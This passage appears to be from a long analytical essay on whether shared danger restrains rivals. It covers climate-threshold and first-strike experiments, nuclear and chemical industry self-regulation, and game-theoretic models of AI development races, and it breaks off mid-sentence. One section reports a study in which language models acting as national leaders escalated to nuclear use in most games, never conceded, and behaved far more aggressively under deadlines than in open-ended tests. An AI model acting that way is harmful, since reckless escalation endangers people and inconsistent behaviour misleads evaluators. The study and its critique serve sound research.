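
Real rivalries are too few, and differ in too many ways, to show exactly what a shared danger does. In a laboratory, researchers can change the danger, keep everything else the same and watch how people respond. But they can't expose volunteers to real ruin, so they have to use small sums of money instead.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

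*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which students played in groups of six, starting with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund and didn't get it back. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, with ten groups at each level of risk.

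| Chance of losing everything if the target is missed | What each player keeps if all pay €20 | What each can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups facing a 10% risk did better on average by keeping their money, so keeping it was not reckless. At 50%, players could expect the same amount whether they paid or not. The 90% result is more worrying because half the groups failed even though their players could expect five times as much if they all paid.

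Paying was worthwhile only if the others paid enough too. If the other five had put in €100 between them, a player who added €20 kept €20 for certain, while one who added nothing kept €4 on average. But if the others had put in only €60, adding €20 was a waste. This is a stag hunt, so even players who wanted to avoid the loss might hold back their money because they doubted that the others would pay.

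Communication can reduce this doubt. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a version of the game by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three players pay the maximum for the first three rounds and the other three pay nothing. Once players could choose, those who had paid nothing, and so were richer, continued to pay much less than the others. Groups avoided the loss far more often when players could announce how much they meant to give, even though these pledges weren't binding.

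### Not knowing where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't know, using 400 students in groups of ten.

Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15. The players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, then secretly decided how many chips to buy.

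| What the players knew | Average number of chips bought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chips needed, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
| 150 chips needed, loss of €10 to €20 | 156 | All 10 groups avoided it |
| 100 to 200 chips needed, loss of €15 | 77 | All 10 groups suffered it |
| 100 to 200 chips needed, loss of €10 to €20 | 80 | All 10 groups suffered it |

Not knowing the size of the loss made little difference, but not knowing the threshold was disastrous. Groups with an unknown threshold proposed higher targets than the others but bought about half as many chips. When the threshold was known, 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged, but when it was unknown, most gave less than their pledge.

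The reason is how much one chip reduces the risk. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has 149 chips, one more costs its buyer €1 and saves him €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, the same chip lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to him. Every chip also pays each player €0.05, so he gets €0.20 for his €1. The ten players together get €2, so they would all gain if everyone bought more, but each does better by leaving it to the others, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt.

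This reasoning also predicts how precisely people must know the threshold. In a later experiment, which Hurlstone and colleagues summarise, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in steps:

| Chips needed | Drop in risk from one more chip | Value of that chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 1 point | €0.20 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | 3.3 points | €0.55 | 0% |
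| 140 to 160 | 5 points | €0.80 | 0% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 points | €1.55 | 40% |
| Exactly 150 | 100 points, for the last chip needed | €15.05 | 80% |

Groups began to succeed only when a chip was worth more to its buyer than its €1 price. How much one person's choice added to the risk mattered more than the size of the possible loss, which was €15 throughout.

In those games, players knew from the beginning how uncertain the threshold was. Hurlstone and colleagues tested the effect of a warning halfway through the game on 240people from an Australian university, who played in groups of six. The threshold was initially a random amount between $0 and $240, and after five of the ten rounds some groups learned that it lay within a narrower range. A range of $108 to $132 led people to contribute more and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably so, while a range of $84 to $156 was too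 wide to help. A precise warning may come too late if the players have already stopped trusting one another.

Other experiments also find less cooperation when people don't know the threshold. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that researchers disagree about whether groups do even worse when they don't know the odds either. However, Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people contribute more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

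This suggests that a clear line is better than a vague danger at stopping small provocations between rivals, such as those between NATO and Russia over Ukraine. But a government that announces a clear line also tells its rival how far it can safely go. The chip game leaves out this problem because no player gains by harming the others.

The game with a known threshold also shows how much damage one person can do. Each of the two failures happened because one player bought far fewer chips than he had pledged. These two players were 1% of the 200 who knew the threshold. As with extremists, a larger group is more likely to include someone like this.

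### Attacking out of fear

In *Trust on the Brink of Armageddon* (2014), Klaus Abbink and Marieke de Haan designed the "first-strike game" to study attacks rather than refusals to pay for safety. It puts two players in the situation Schelling described, where each might attack solely out of fear that the other will attack first.

A player who attacks in such a game may be frightened, or may enjoy hurting the other player. Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi separated these motives in *Preemptive Strike* (2013). They gave two players a button each. Pressing it cost the attacker a little, cost the victim much more, and stopped the victim from pressing his own. In a second version only one player had a button, so he had nothing to fear, and any attack had to come from another motive, such as spite.

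People attacked more often when both had a button, so fear alone made some of them strike a stranger who had done nothing to them. The same researchers repeated the experiment with 176 people divided into arbitrary groups and again found that fear led to attacks and spite did not. People were no more likely to attack a member of the other group than one of their own.

This is some evidence against Fearon's view that fear of a surprise attack rarely starts a fight by itself. But he was thinking of states that can reassure each other, and these players couldn't talk. Pressing the button also gave complete protection because the victim couldn't hit back, so the game provides little evidence about rivals with a second-strike capability.

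### Racing ahead of a competitor

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* whether competition leads people to take risks in developing a technology. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and immediately paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the two split the prize if they tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with that player's share of Unsafe moves, to a maximum of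 10%, 60% or 90%.

Here is what a player could expect from a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe | Share of Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 10%, two reckless players did slightly better than two careful ones. At 90%, the reckless pair did far worse, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The fourth column helps explain why. A single Unsafe move was enough to beat a careful rival, and even at the highest setting it carried only a 10% risk. Each player therefore had a strong reason to make at least one Unsafe move, and to expect the other to do the same.

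Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also measured how willing each person was to gamble, but this didn't predict who chose Unsafe.

The opponent's last choice better predicted whether a player would choose Unsafe. The odds roughly doubled if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This may exaggerate how strongly people react to each other, because some pairs were more reckless than others from the start. In an analysis that allows for these differences, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

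The evidence for the effect in the title is even weaker. Players who were behind seemed more likely to choose Unsafe, but the result was only just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both effects only after their original predictions had failed, and describe the findings as exploratory.

Under the experiment's rules, a player who was behind might take more risks because only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback. Someone who expected to lose could therefore choose Unsafe without danger. A shared catastrophe would harm the trailing company as well. The experiment tested how people race when the risk is private, so it doesn't show whether they would slow down if one player's accident could ruin both.

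### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both models announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the software sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one and told only that model.

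| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened all-out attack | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After one side took a nuclear action, ranging from an alert to an attack, the other reduced its level of force only 25% of the time. The models could also choose from eight concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one.

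All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because an accident made its choices more extreme.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it had a deadline. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline it used them every time and won 75%. A test without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

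The models behaved very differently from human leaders since 1945. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, but also that humans may simply have been lucky. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving language models and human national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. They also found that the models could be more aggressive.

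But Payne's games were a poor test of mutual destruction because every game had a winner, even those that ended in all-out nuclear war. The scenarios also encouraged risk. Some included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders it could play had a reputation for taking chances. A model that escalates under these conditions may be playing its role and trying to win.

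Small changes in the setting might also change the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his simulations in English and asks whether associations specific to another language, such as Japanese, could make a model more restrained.

### What small stakes leave out

Barrett and Dannenberg gave every student an extra €20 that could not be spent on chips, so that nobody would lose money overall. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, the worst setback cost a player a few pounds acquired within the previous half hour.

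Larger sums wouldn't necessarily change the results. If Barrett and Dannenberg had multiplied every price and payment by 1,000, a chip that cost €1,000 would still have been worth only €200 to its buyer. The students' attitudes to risk didn't noticeably affect how many chips they bought, so the extra caution people usually show with large sums may not have affected it either.

A real catastrophe, however, may be much worse relative to the price of avoiding it. Suppose the chips cost the same and the threshold is still somewhere between 100 and 200, but the loss is €100 instead of €15. Each chip in that range then lowers the buyer's expected loss by €1, which together with the extra €0.05 is slightly more than the chip costs. If everyone else buys all 20 of their chips, the last player gains by doing so too. Cooperation can therefore survive an uncertain threshold if the loss is large enough.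 Barrett and Dannenberg couldn't have tested this with the same prices, because each student had only €31 to lose.

We also can't assume that the risk of real ruin would make people more careful. Someone who fears for his life may hold back where a student in an experiment would take a chance, but he may also strike first because waiting seems too dangerous, as in the earlier example of surprise attack.

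The choice of participants is less of a problem than it might seem. Most were students, though the race experiment drew people of about 46 nationalities. National leaders are older and have advisers, and they have usually competed hard for power, which could make them either more careful or more willing to gamble. More importantly, each student bore the losses from his own mistakes, whereas a leader can leave much of the loss to others, so in this respect the experiments probably make restraint look easier than it is.

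## Have firms in dangerous industries policed one another after an accident?

After a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American nuclear companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and it probably helped make them safer. Chemical companies adopted a common safety programme after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, but companies in the programme cut their pollution no faster than other firms. Both industries feared that another accident at one company would hurt every company in the industry.

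### How one firm's accident harms its competitors

People who live near a chemical plant can't easily tell whether its owner is careful, so an accident at one company makes them distrust the others too. Regulators may tighten the rules for the whole industry, and insurers may raise everyone's premiums. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), treat this shared reputation as a kind of common property that any firm can damage. They quote a 1985 report that insurers had become wary of any business involving chemicals, even if it posed no hazard to the public. They also cite research in which one company's drug recall lowered the combined share value of 50 competitors by 1%.

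Accidents don't always hurt a firm's competitors, and competitors that expect to profit from an accident have little reason to prevent it. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, oil prices rose. Patten and Nance, in *Regulatory cost effects in a good news environment*, found that shares in 25 other oil companies gained value over the next fifteen trading days, although the threat of tighter regulation limited the gains for some of them.

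Even when an accident at one firm would hurt every firm, a careless firm may not take precautions voluntarily. Suppose an accident at any of 50 firms would cost each of them 100. One firm has a 1% chance of an accident each year and could halve it by spending 2 a year on precautions. This would save the 50 firms a total of 25 a year on average, but the careless firm's share would be only 0.5, less than it would spend, so it doesn't take the precautions. It would take them if it otherwise faced a penalty of more than 1.5 a year.

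Inspecting the firm and enforcing the penalty might cost 5 a year. None of the other 49 firms would pay that alone to save 0.5, but split among them it comes to only about 0.1 each. Any of them could refuse to pay and still enjoy the added safety. Competitors who want to police one another therefore need a way to make everyone contribute, and a penalty large enough to matter to a careless firm.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

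At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Its operators made a similar mistake, but their reactor was running at low power and they corrected it in time. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

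The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the founding chairman, who said that after the accident "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

If a reactor accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, U.S. law requires the owners of all the other large reactors to help pay. In 1988 Congress raised the maximum they could owe from $5 million to $63 million per reactor. The companies also feared that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power altogether.

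The institute sends a team to each plant every year or two. The inspectors, some of them borrowed from other nuclear companies, spend about two weeks watching how people work, and the institute then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but reveals them at a yearly meeting of the companies' chief executives. An executive whose plant has done badly faces a few dozen people who know him and could lose money through his negligence.

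A bad grade can also cost a company money, because the insurer that the companies jointly own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires its customers to belong to the institute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can close a plant. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the institute has twice shown the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

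The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the institute depended on the regulator. The institute's inspectors had criticised the plant for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not fixed the problems. In March 1987 the commission ordered the company to shut down both reactors after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The company drew up a recovery plan, but early in 1988 the institute's president, Zack Pate, told the company that the plan was inadequate because top management was at fault. The chairman and the president of the company soon left, and the reactors restarted in 1989.

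Pate's criticism had much more force once the plant was idle and the company needed the commission's permission to restart it. But the commission might not have forced out the company's leaders by itself.

### How much of the improvement was the institute's doing?

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. The average reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times in 1980, but fewer than twice a year by the early 1990s. Workers' combined radiation dose per reactor fell by more than half over the same period.

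Rees regards the institute as a surprising success. Its contribution to the improvement is hard to measure because every nuclear company joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, including better training and control rooms, and the companies were gaining experience. They also had a financial reason to avoid unexpected shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing.

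Fewer shutdowns don't prove that a catastrophe has become less likely either. American commercial reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, and have run for more than 4,500 since without another accident on that scale. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 500 per reactor each year, the chance of going that long without one would be about 1 in 8,000. But if the risk had been 1 in 2,000 all along, there would be a 22% chance of an accident in the earlier period and a 10% chance of none in the later one. The record is good evidence that the risk is now below 1 in 500, but weaker evidence that it has fallen.

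The institute has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the sticking valve, found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Neither the institute nor the regulator had caught the damage in time.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

The plant at Bhopal belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. A vice president of Dow Chemical later said he had realised that his company could have the best safety record in the world and still suffer from another company's accident.

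In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body in the United States, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. It had ten principles and more than 100 recommended practices, covering areas such as emergency planning and pollution. But it didn't set a level of performance that firms had to reach. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the programme, but it never did so in the 1990s.

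King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked without penalties. They used data on toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size that made similar products. Their data included 130 programme members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

The firms that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the rest, as we would expect if those with the most to lose from a bad reputation do the most to protect it. They were also dirtier than comparable firms. A firm with a poor record may want to join because membership makes it look like the more careful members.

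Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. After the programme began, non-members' yearly emission cuts grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by about 2. The whole industry nearly halved its toxic emissions over the decade, so a member could cite real progress that had little to do with the programme.

Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. They may also have made the easiest cuts before 1990. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme slowed its members' progress in cutting emissions, and more confident that it didn't speed it up.

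### What happened to competitors' share prices

Barnett and King looked at a different kind of benefit. They studied 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal. They measured how the shares of 735 firms with chemical operations moved in the five days after an accident, compared with the movement expected from the wider stock market. Each accident killed or injured at least one person, and the average one injured three or four workers.

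| Period | Fall in competitors' share prices after an average accident |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and the programme (1985–89) | About 1.1% |
| After the programme began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

In the late 1980s, a company worth $1 billion could thus expect to lose about $11 million, or 1.1% of its value, because of an accident at a competitor's plant. Companies that had an accident themselves lost about 1.4% on average over the whole period, so competitors in the late 1980s lost almost as much.

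Barnett and King checked whether the losses shrank after 1989 simply because people were forgetting Bhopal, but found no clear sign of a gradual decline. They also found that accidents at members' plants did less harm to other firms once the programme had begun, even after they allowed for differences between years. Firms outside the programme benefited as much as those inside it.

Barnett and King attribute this to members becoming more open. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, explained the dangers to local officials and helped one another respond quickly to emergencies, so an accident came as less of a shock. Barnett and King didn't measure this openness directly, but the explanation fits their results.

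If they are right, the programme protected firms from the consequences of one another's accidents without necessarily making the accidents rarer. It also weakened their reason to police one another, because a firm has less reason to care how a competitor's plant is run when an explosion there no longer costs it 1.1% of its own value.

### Did outside inspection help?

Two later studies of the early programme, both covering 1988 to 2001, give a more mixed picture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, allowed for the kinds of firms that chose to join and found that joining raised a plant's pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used similar methods and found that joining made accidents less common. Both results could be right, because members had more reason to press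 one another about accidents than about pollution. An explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry, while few people notice a plant's routine emissions.

The association began requiring independent audits in 2005, and every member had to complete them by the end of 2007. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) tested whether the requirement reduced pollution, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) tested whether it reduced accidents.

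| Study | Years | Plants | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 1987–96 | 3,606 | Members cut pollution no faster |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 1988–2001 | 3,278 | Joining raised toxic pollution by 15.9% |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 1988–2001 | 2,963 | Joining reduced accidents |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 821 | Audits had no discernible effect on pollution |
| Li and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 1,136 | Audits had no significant effect on accidents |

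The audits may have made little difference because auditors checked that a company had a system for managing safety and pollution, not that its emissions were low. Another possible reason is that the law came to require non-members to do most of the same things. Government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002, according to an early draft of the pollution study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Serious accidents are also rare, so a study of this size could miss a modest reduction.

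### Why the nuclear scheme was stronger

| | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care before 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every nuclear company, a few dozen in all | At most 160 of about 1,500 firms |
| Who checked their conduct | Visiting inspectors, some from other companies | Each firm checked itself |
| Penalty for bad conduct | Disgrace among chief executives and higher premiums | Expulsion, which the association never used |
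| Regulator | Could act on the institute's findings and close a plant | Had no comparable role in the programme |

King and Lenox add that nuclear companies competed less with one another. Most of them were local monopolies, and state commissions let them charge customers enough to cover approved costs. A company that spent more on safety didn't lose sales to a careless one, as a chemical firm might.

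We can't tell which difference mattered most from only two industries that differ in so many ways. But the chemical industry's experience after 2005 suggests that outside inspection does little without a penalty for poor results, and Peach Bottom suggests that even thorough inspection and disapproval from peers may not be enough. King similarly says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective schemes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and also need impartial checks.

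The nuclear institute's role resembles in-group policing, in which a group punishes its own offenders so that outsiders don't punish everyone. The chemical association had much the same motive but lacked the power to punish its members. Competition law limits how far a trade association may do so, whereas a medieval town could fine a merchant who endangered his neighbours' trade.

### Do such schemes exist to keep out regulators and competitors?

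Critics suspect that industries police themselves mainly to avoid stricter laws. Avoiding them was part of the motive for Responsible Care. The Chemical Manufacturers Association began as a way to protect firms from harmful regulation, and it spent millions on advertisements to improve the industry's image.

If the programme was meant to prevent new laws, it largely failed, because federal rules on preventing chemical accidents followed in the 1990s. It may still have delayed or softened some of them, but that is hard to test.

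The nuclear industry had more success for a time. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to rely on the institute's training programme instead of issuing binding rules. A federal court ruled in 1990 that Congress had required such rules, and the commission issued them in 1993. But in 1992 the same court allowed the commission to keep the institute's reports secret. Secrecy may encourage plant workers to speak frankly to inspectors, but it also prevents the public from judging how well the institute does its work.

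A safety scheme can be genuine even if firms adopt it to avoid regulation. Stricter laws are one of the losses that firms share after an accident, so fear of them can be a good reason to prevent one. But looking safe may be cheaper than being safe. King and Lenox contrast chemical firms with fishermen who share a fishing ground. Fishermen who catch too much run out of fish regardless of their reputation, but pollution hurts a chemical firm mainly through its reputation, which advertising can also improve.

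There is less evidence that these schemes shut out new competitors. Most American chemical firms never joined Responsible Care and kept operating. A new nuclear company would have found it hard to get insurance without joining the institute, but hardly anyone was trying to enter the industry because orders for new reactors had stopped.

The worry is still reasonable, because an association strong enough to punish a dangerous firm could also punish one that charged lower prices. King and Lenox therefore recommend leaving penalties to well-informed outsiders, such as a regulator or an independent inspector, who don't profit when a firm closes.

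## Can a shared risk of disaster slow a race between AI developers?

A company developing artificial intelligence (AI) can gain a great deal by releasing a powerful system before its competitors, but a system that escaped human control could ruin them all. Researchers have built several formal models of such a race but disagree about whether the shared danger slows it. Much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about what will happen if one developer waits.

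Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early and influential model of a race between AI teams, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (enough to rule out disaster), and more care slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus care wins, and the winner's care determines the risk of disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that one of them is 0.3 ahead in capability. If each thinks the other's victory is no better than a disaster, the trailing team takes no care at all. The leader can then raise its own level of care only to 0.3 without being overtaken, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If a safe victory by the rival is worth half as much as one's own, the leader can raise its care to 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. The trailing team could then win only by cutting its own care below 0.3, which would be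 no better for it than letting the more careful leader win.

In this model, disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival, so the model can't show whether a catastrophe far worse than defeat would restrain developers. Later models allow for such a catastrophe.

### A loss that drops out of the choice

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the risk of a shared catastrophe doesn't slow the race, however large the catastrophe. In Tan's model, two rivals are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. If the system is safe, the first to deploy it (the leader) takes most of its value and the other (the follower) gets a small share. If it isn't safe, both suffer the same loss.

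Let V be the value of a safe system and D each side's loss from a disaster. Suppose deployment costs the leader 10, the follower's share is 0.1, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. The two sides can then expect:

leader = 0.9 × 0.8 × V − 0.2 × D − 10

follower = 0.1 × 0.8 × V − 0.2 × D

The expected loss from disaster, 0.2 × D, appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect a rival's choice between leading and following. Leading is better if 0.72V − 10 is more than 0.08V, so each side deploys once V exceeds 10 ÷ 0.64, or about 15.6.

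Deployment is worthwhile in itself for the leader only if 0.72V is more than 10 + 0.2D, and this threshold rises with the loss, D.

| Loss from disaster (D) | Value that triggers deployment | Value that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.6 | 41.7 |
| 1,000 | 15.6 | 291.7 |

Between the two values, each side deploys a system that it expects will leave it worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He concludes that even a serious accident would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise everyone's estimate of D.

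A developer that thinks its system is safer than its rival's has an added incentive to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Suppose it believes that its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. If D is 100, letting the rival lead adds 5 to its expected loss, and the value that triggers deployment falls from 15.6 to about 7.8. If D is 200, the added loss is 10, which equals the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from going first. In this case, a greater catastrophe speeds up the race. Both rivals may have this incentive, even though at most one of them can be the safer one.

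Tan's remedies make the two lines differ. If the leader alone had to pay a further 100 after an unsafe deployment, the trigger would rise from 15.6 to 46.9. Developers would have to deposit the money beforehand, because nobody could collect it after a real catastrophe. Alternatively, the winner could promise to share its gains. If the two sides split them equally, neither would have any reason to go first.

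### A danger that one firm can lower

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a steady speed below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently, and the risk can grow as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety research does.

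In one of their examples, a firm's own development at full speed raises its profit at a rate of 2 per period, its rival's development lowers that profit at a rate of 1, and the firm discounts future profit at a rate of 3. Safety research moves at half of full speed. The profit and discount rates need not be extreme, because a period can be any length. If it is 20 years, they come to 10%, 5% and 15% a year.

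The danger changes during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the changing danger does. They compare it with two cutoffs:

- **The lower cutoff is 0.5.** If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If both pace, it grows at half that rate. Racing therefore adds 0.5 to growth, and below this level of hazard the extra growth is worth the danger.
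- **The upper cutoff is 1.0.** A firm that slows to half speed while its rival races on gives up growth of 2 × 0.5 = 1. Above this level of hazard, even a firm facing a determined racer gains by slowing down for a while if it is ahead.

The second result depends on the danger coming only from the more capable firm. The danger grows with how far that firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, so if it slows down, both firms are safer until its rival catches up.

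Starting from a tie at the edge of safety, a firm can expect the following for each unit of its current profit:

| Effective hazard | If both pace | If both race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.435 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.345 | Both pacing and racing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.313 | Only pacing |

Fudenberg and Koh work through the example in the middle row. Both firms prefer pacing, and neither gains by abandoning it, because a firm that breaks away prompts its rival to race too and gets 0.345 instead of 0.40. But if each expects the other to race, both will race. A firm with a slight lead could pace until its rival caught up and then start racing again, but it would get only 0.340, slightly less than if it raced at once.

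A high hazard doesn't guarantee safety, even if pacing is the only one of the two equilibria left. If two tied firms are already too far ahead of safety research, they keep racing, because they would have to give up too much growth while waiting for it to catch up and would still be in danger during the wait. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If it moved at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

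Firms in this model care about disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. It would be harder if the people in charge expected to sell their shares before a disaster.

### Does Tan's model rule out waiting together?

Tan compares leading with following a rival who deploys anyway, but he doesn't say what the two sides get if neither deploys. Suppose the system in his example is worth 30 and each side gets 0 if both wait.

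| | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −8.4 | −188.4 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −17.6 | −197.6 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Deploying first is 9.2 better than following in both columns, which is Tan's result. But a developer doesn't know that its rival will deploy. If D is 100, waiting is better as long as the developer thinks the chance of its rival deploying is below 48%. If D is 1,000, that threshold rises to 95%. Once we add the last row, the game is a stag hunt, and a greater catastrophe does give developers a reason to hold back.

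Tan therefore leaves joint waiting out of his model but does not show that it is impossible. He justifies the omission by saying the race is already under way, so a rival's acceleration is the default. His comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much this assumption matters. There he assumes instead that a side that waits survives and loses nothing, and the value needed to justify a first strike then rises with D. He also describes an earlier model by the economist Helen Weeds in which two firms both delay an uncertain investment, like marathon runners who hold back until one of them sprints.

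Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they doubt that any opponent is. They argue that a country can influence its opponent's choice, partly because its own racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

Tan could object that waiting is more dangerous than Fudenberg and Koh suppose. In their model, a firm that falls behind earns less but can keep developing and may catch up. In Tan's model, the first safe AGI gives its owner nearly everything, and the follower can never catch up. If a short lead is decisive, a developer needs to be very sure that its rival will also pause before it pauses itself. The two models therefore differ in method and on two questions of fact, namely whether one developer's pause makes a disaster less likely and whether that developer could recover if its rival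 went ahead.

### Races between countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation study, covers both of the situations that Tan and his critics have in mind. In its model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI, and both are harmed if either accelerates.

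Suppose the first country to develop AGI gets 100 and the other gets 20. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances, but one that keeps to the normal pace against an accelerating rival has only a 25% chance of being first. Here is what a country can expect:

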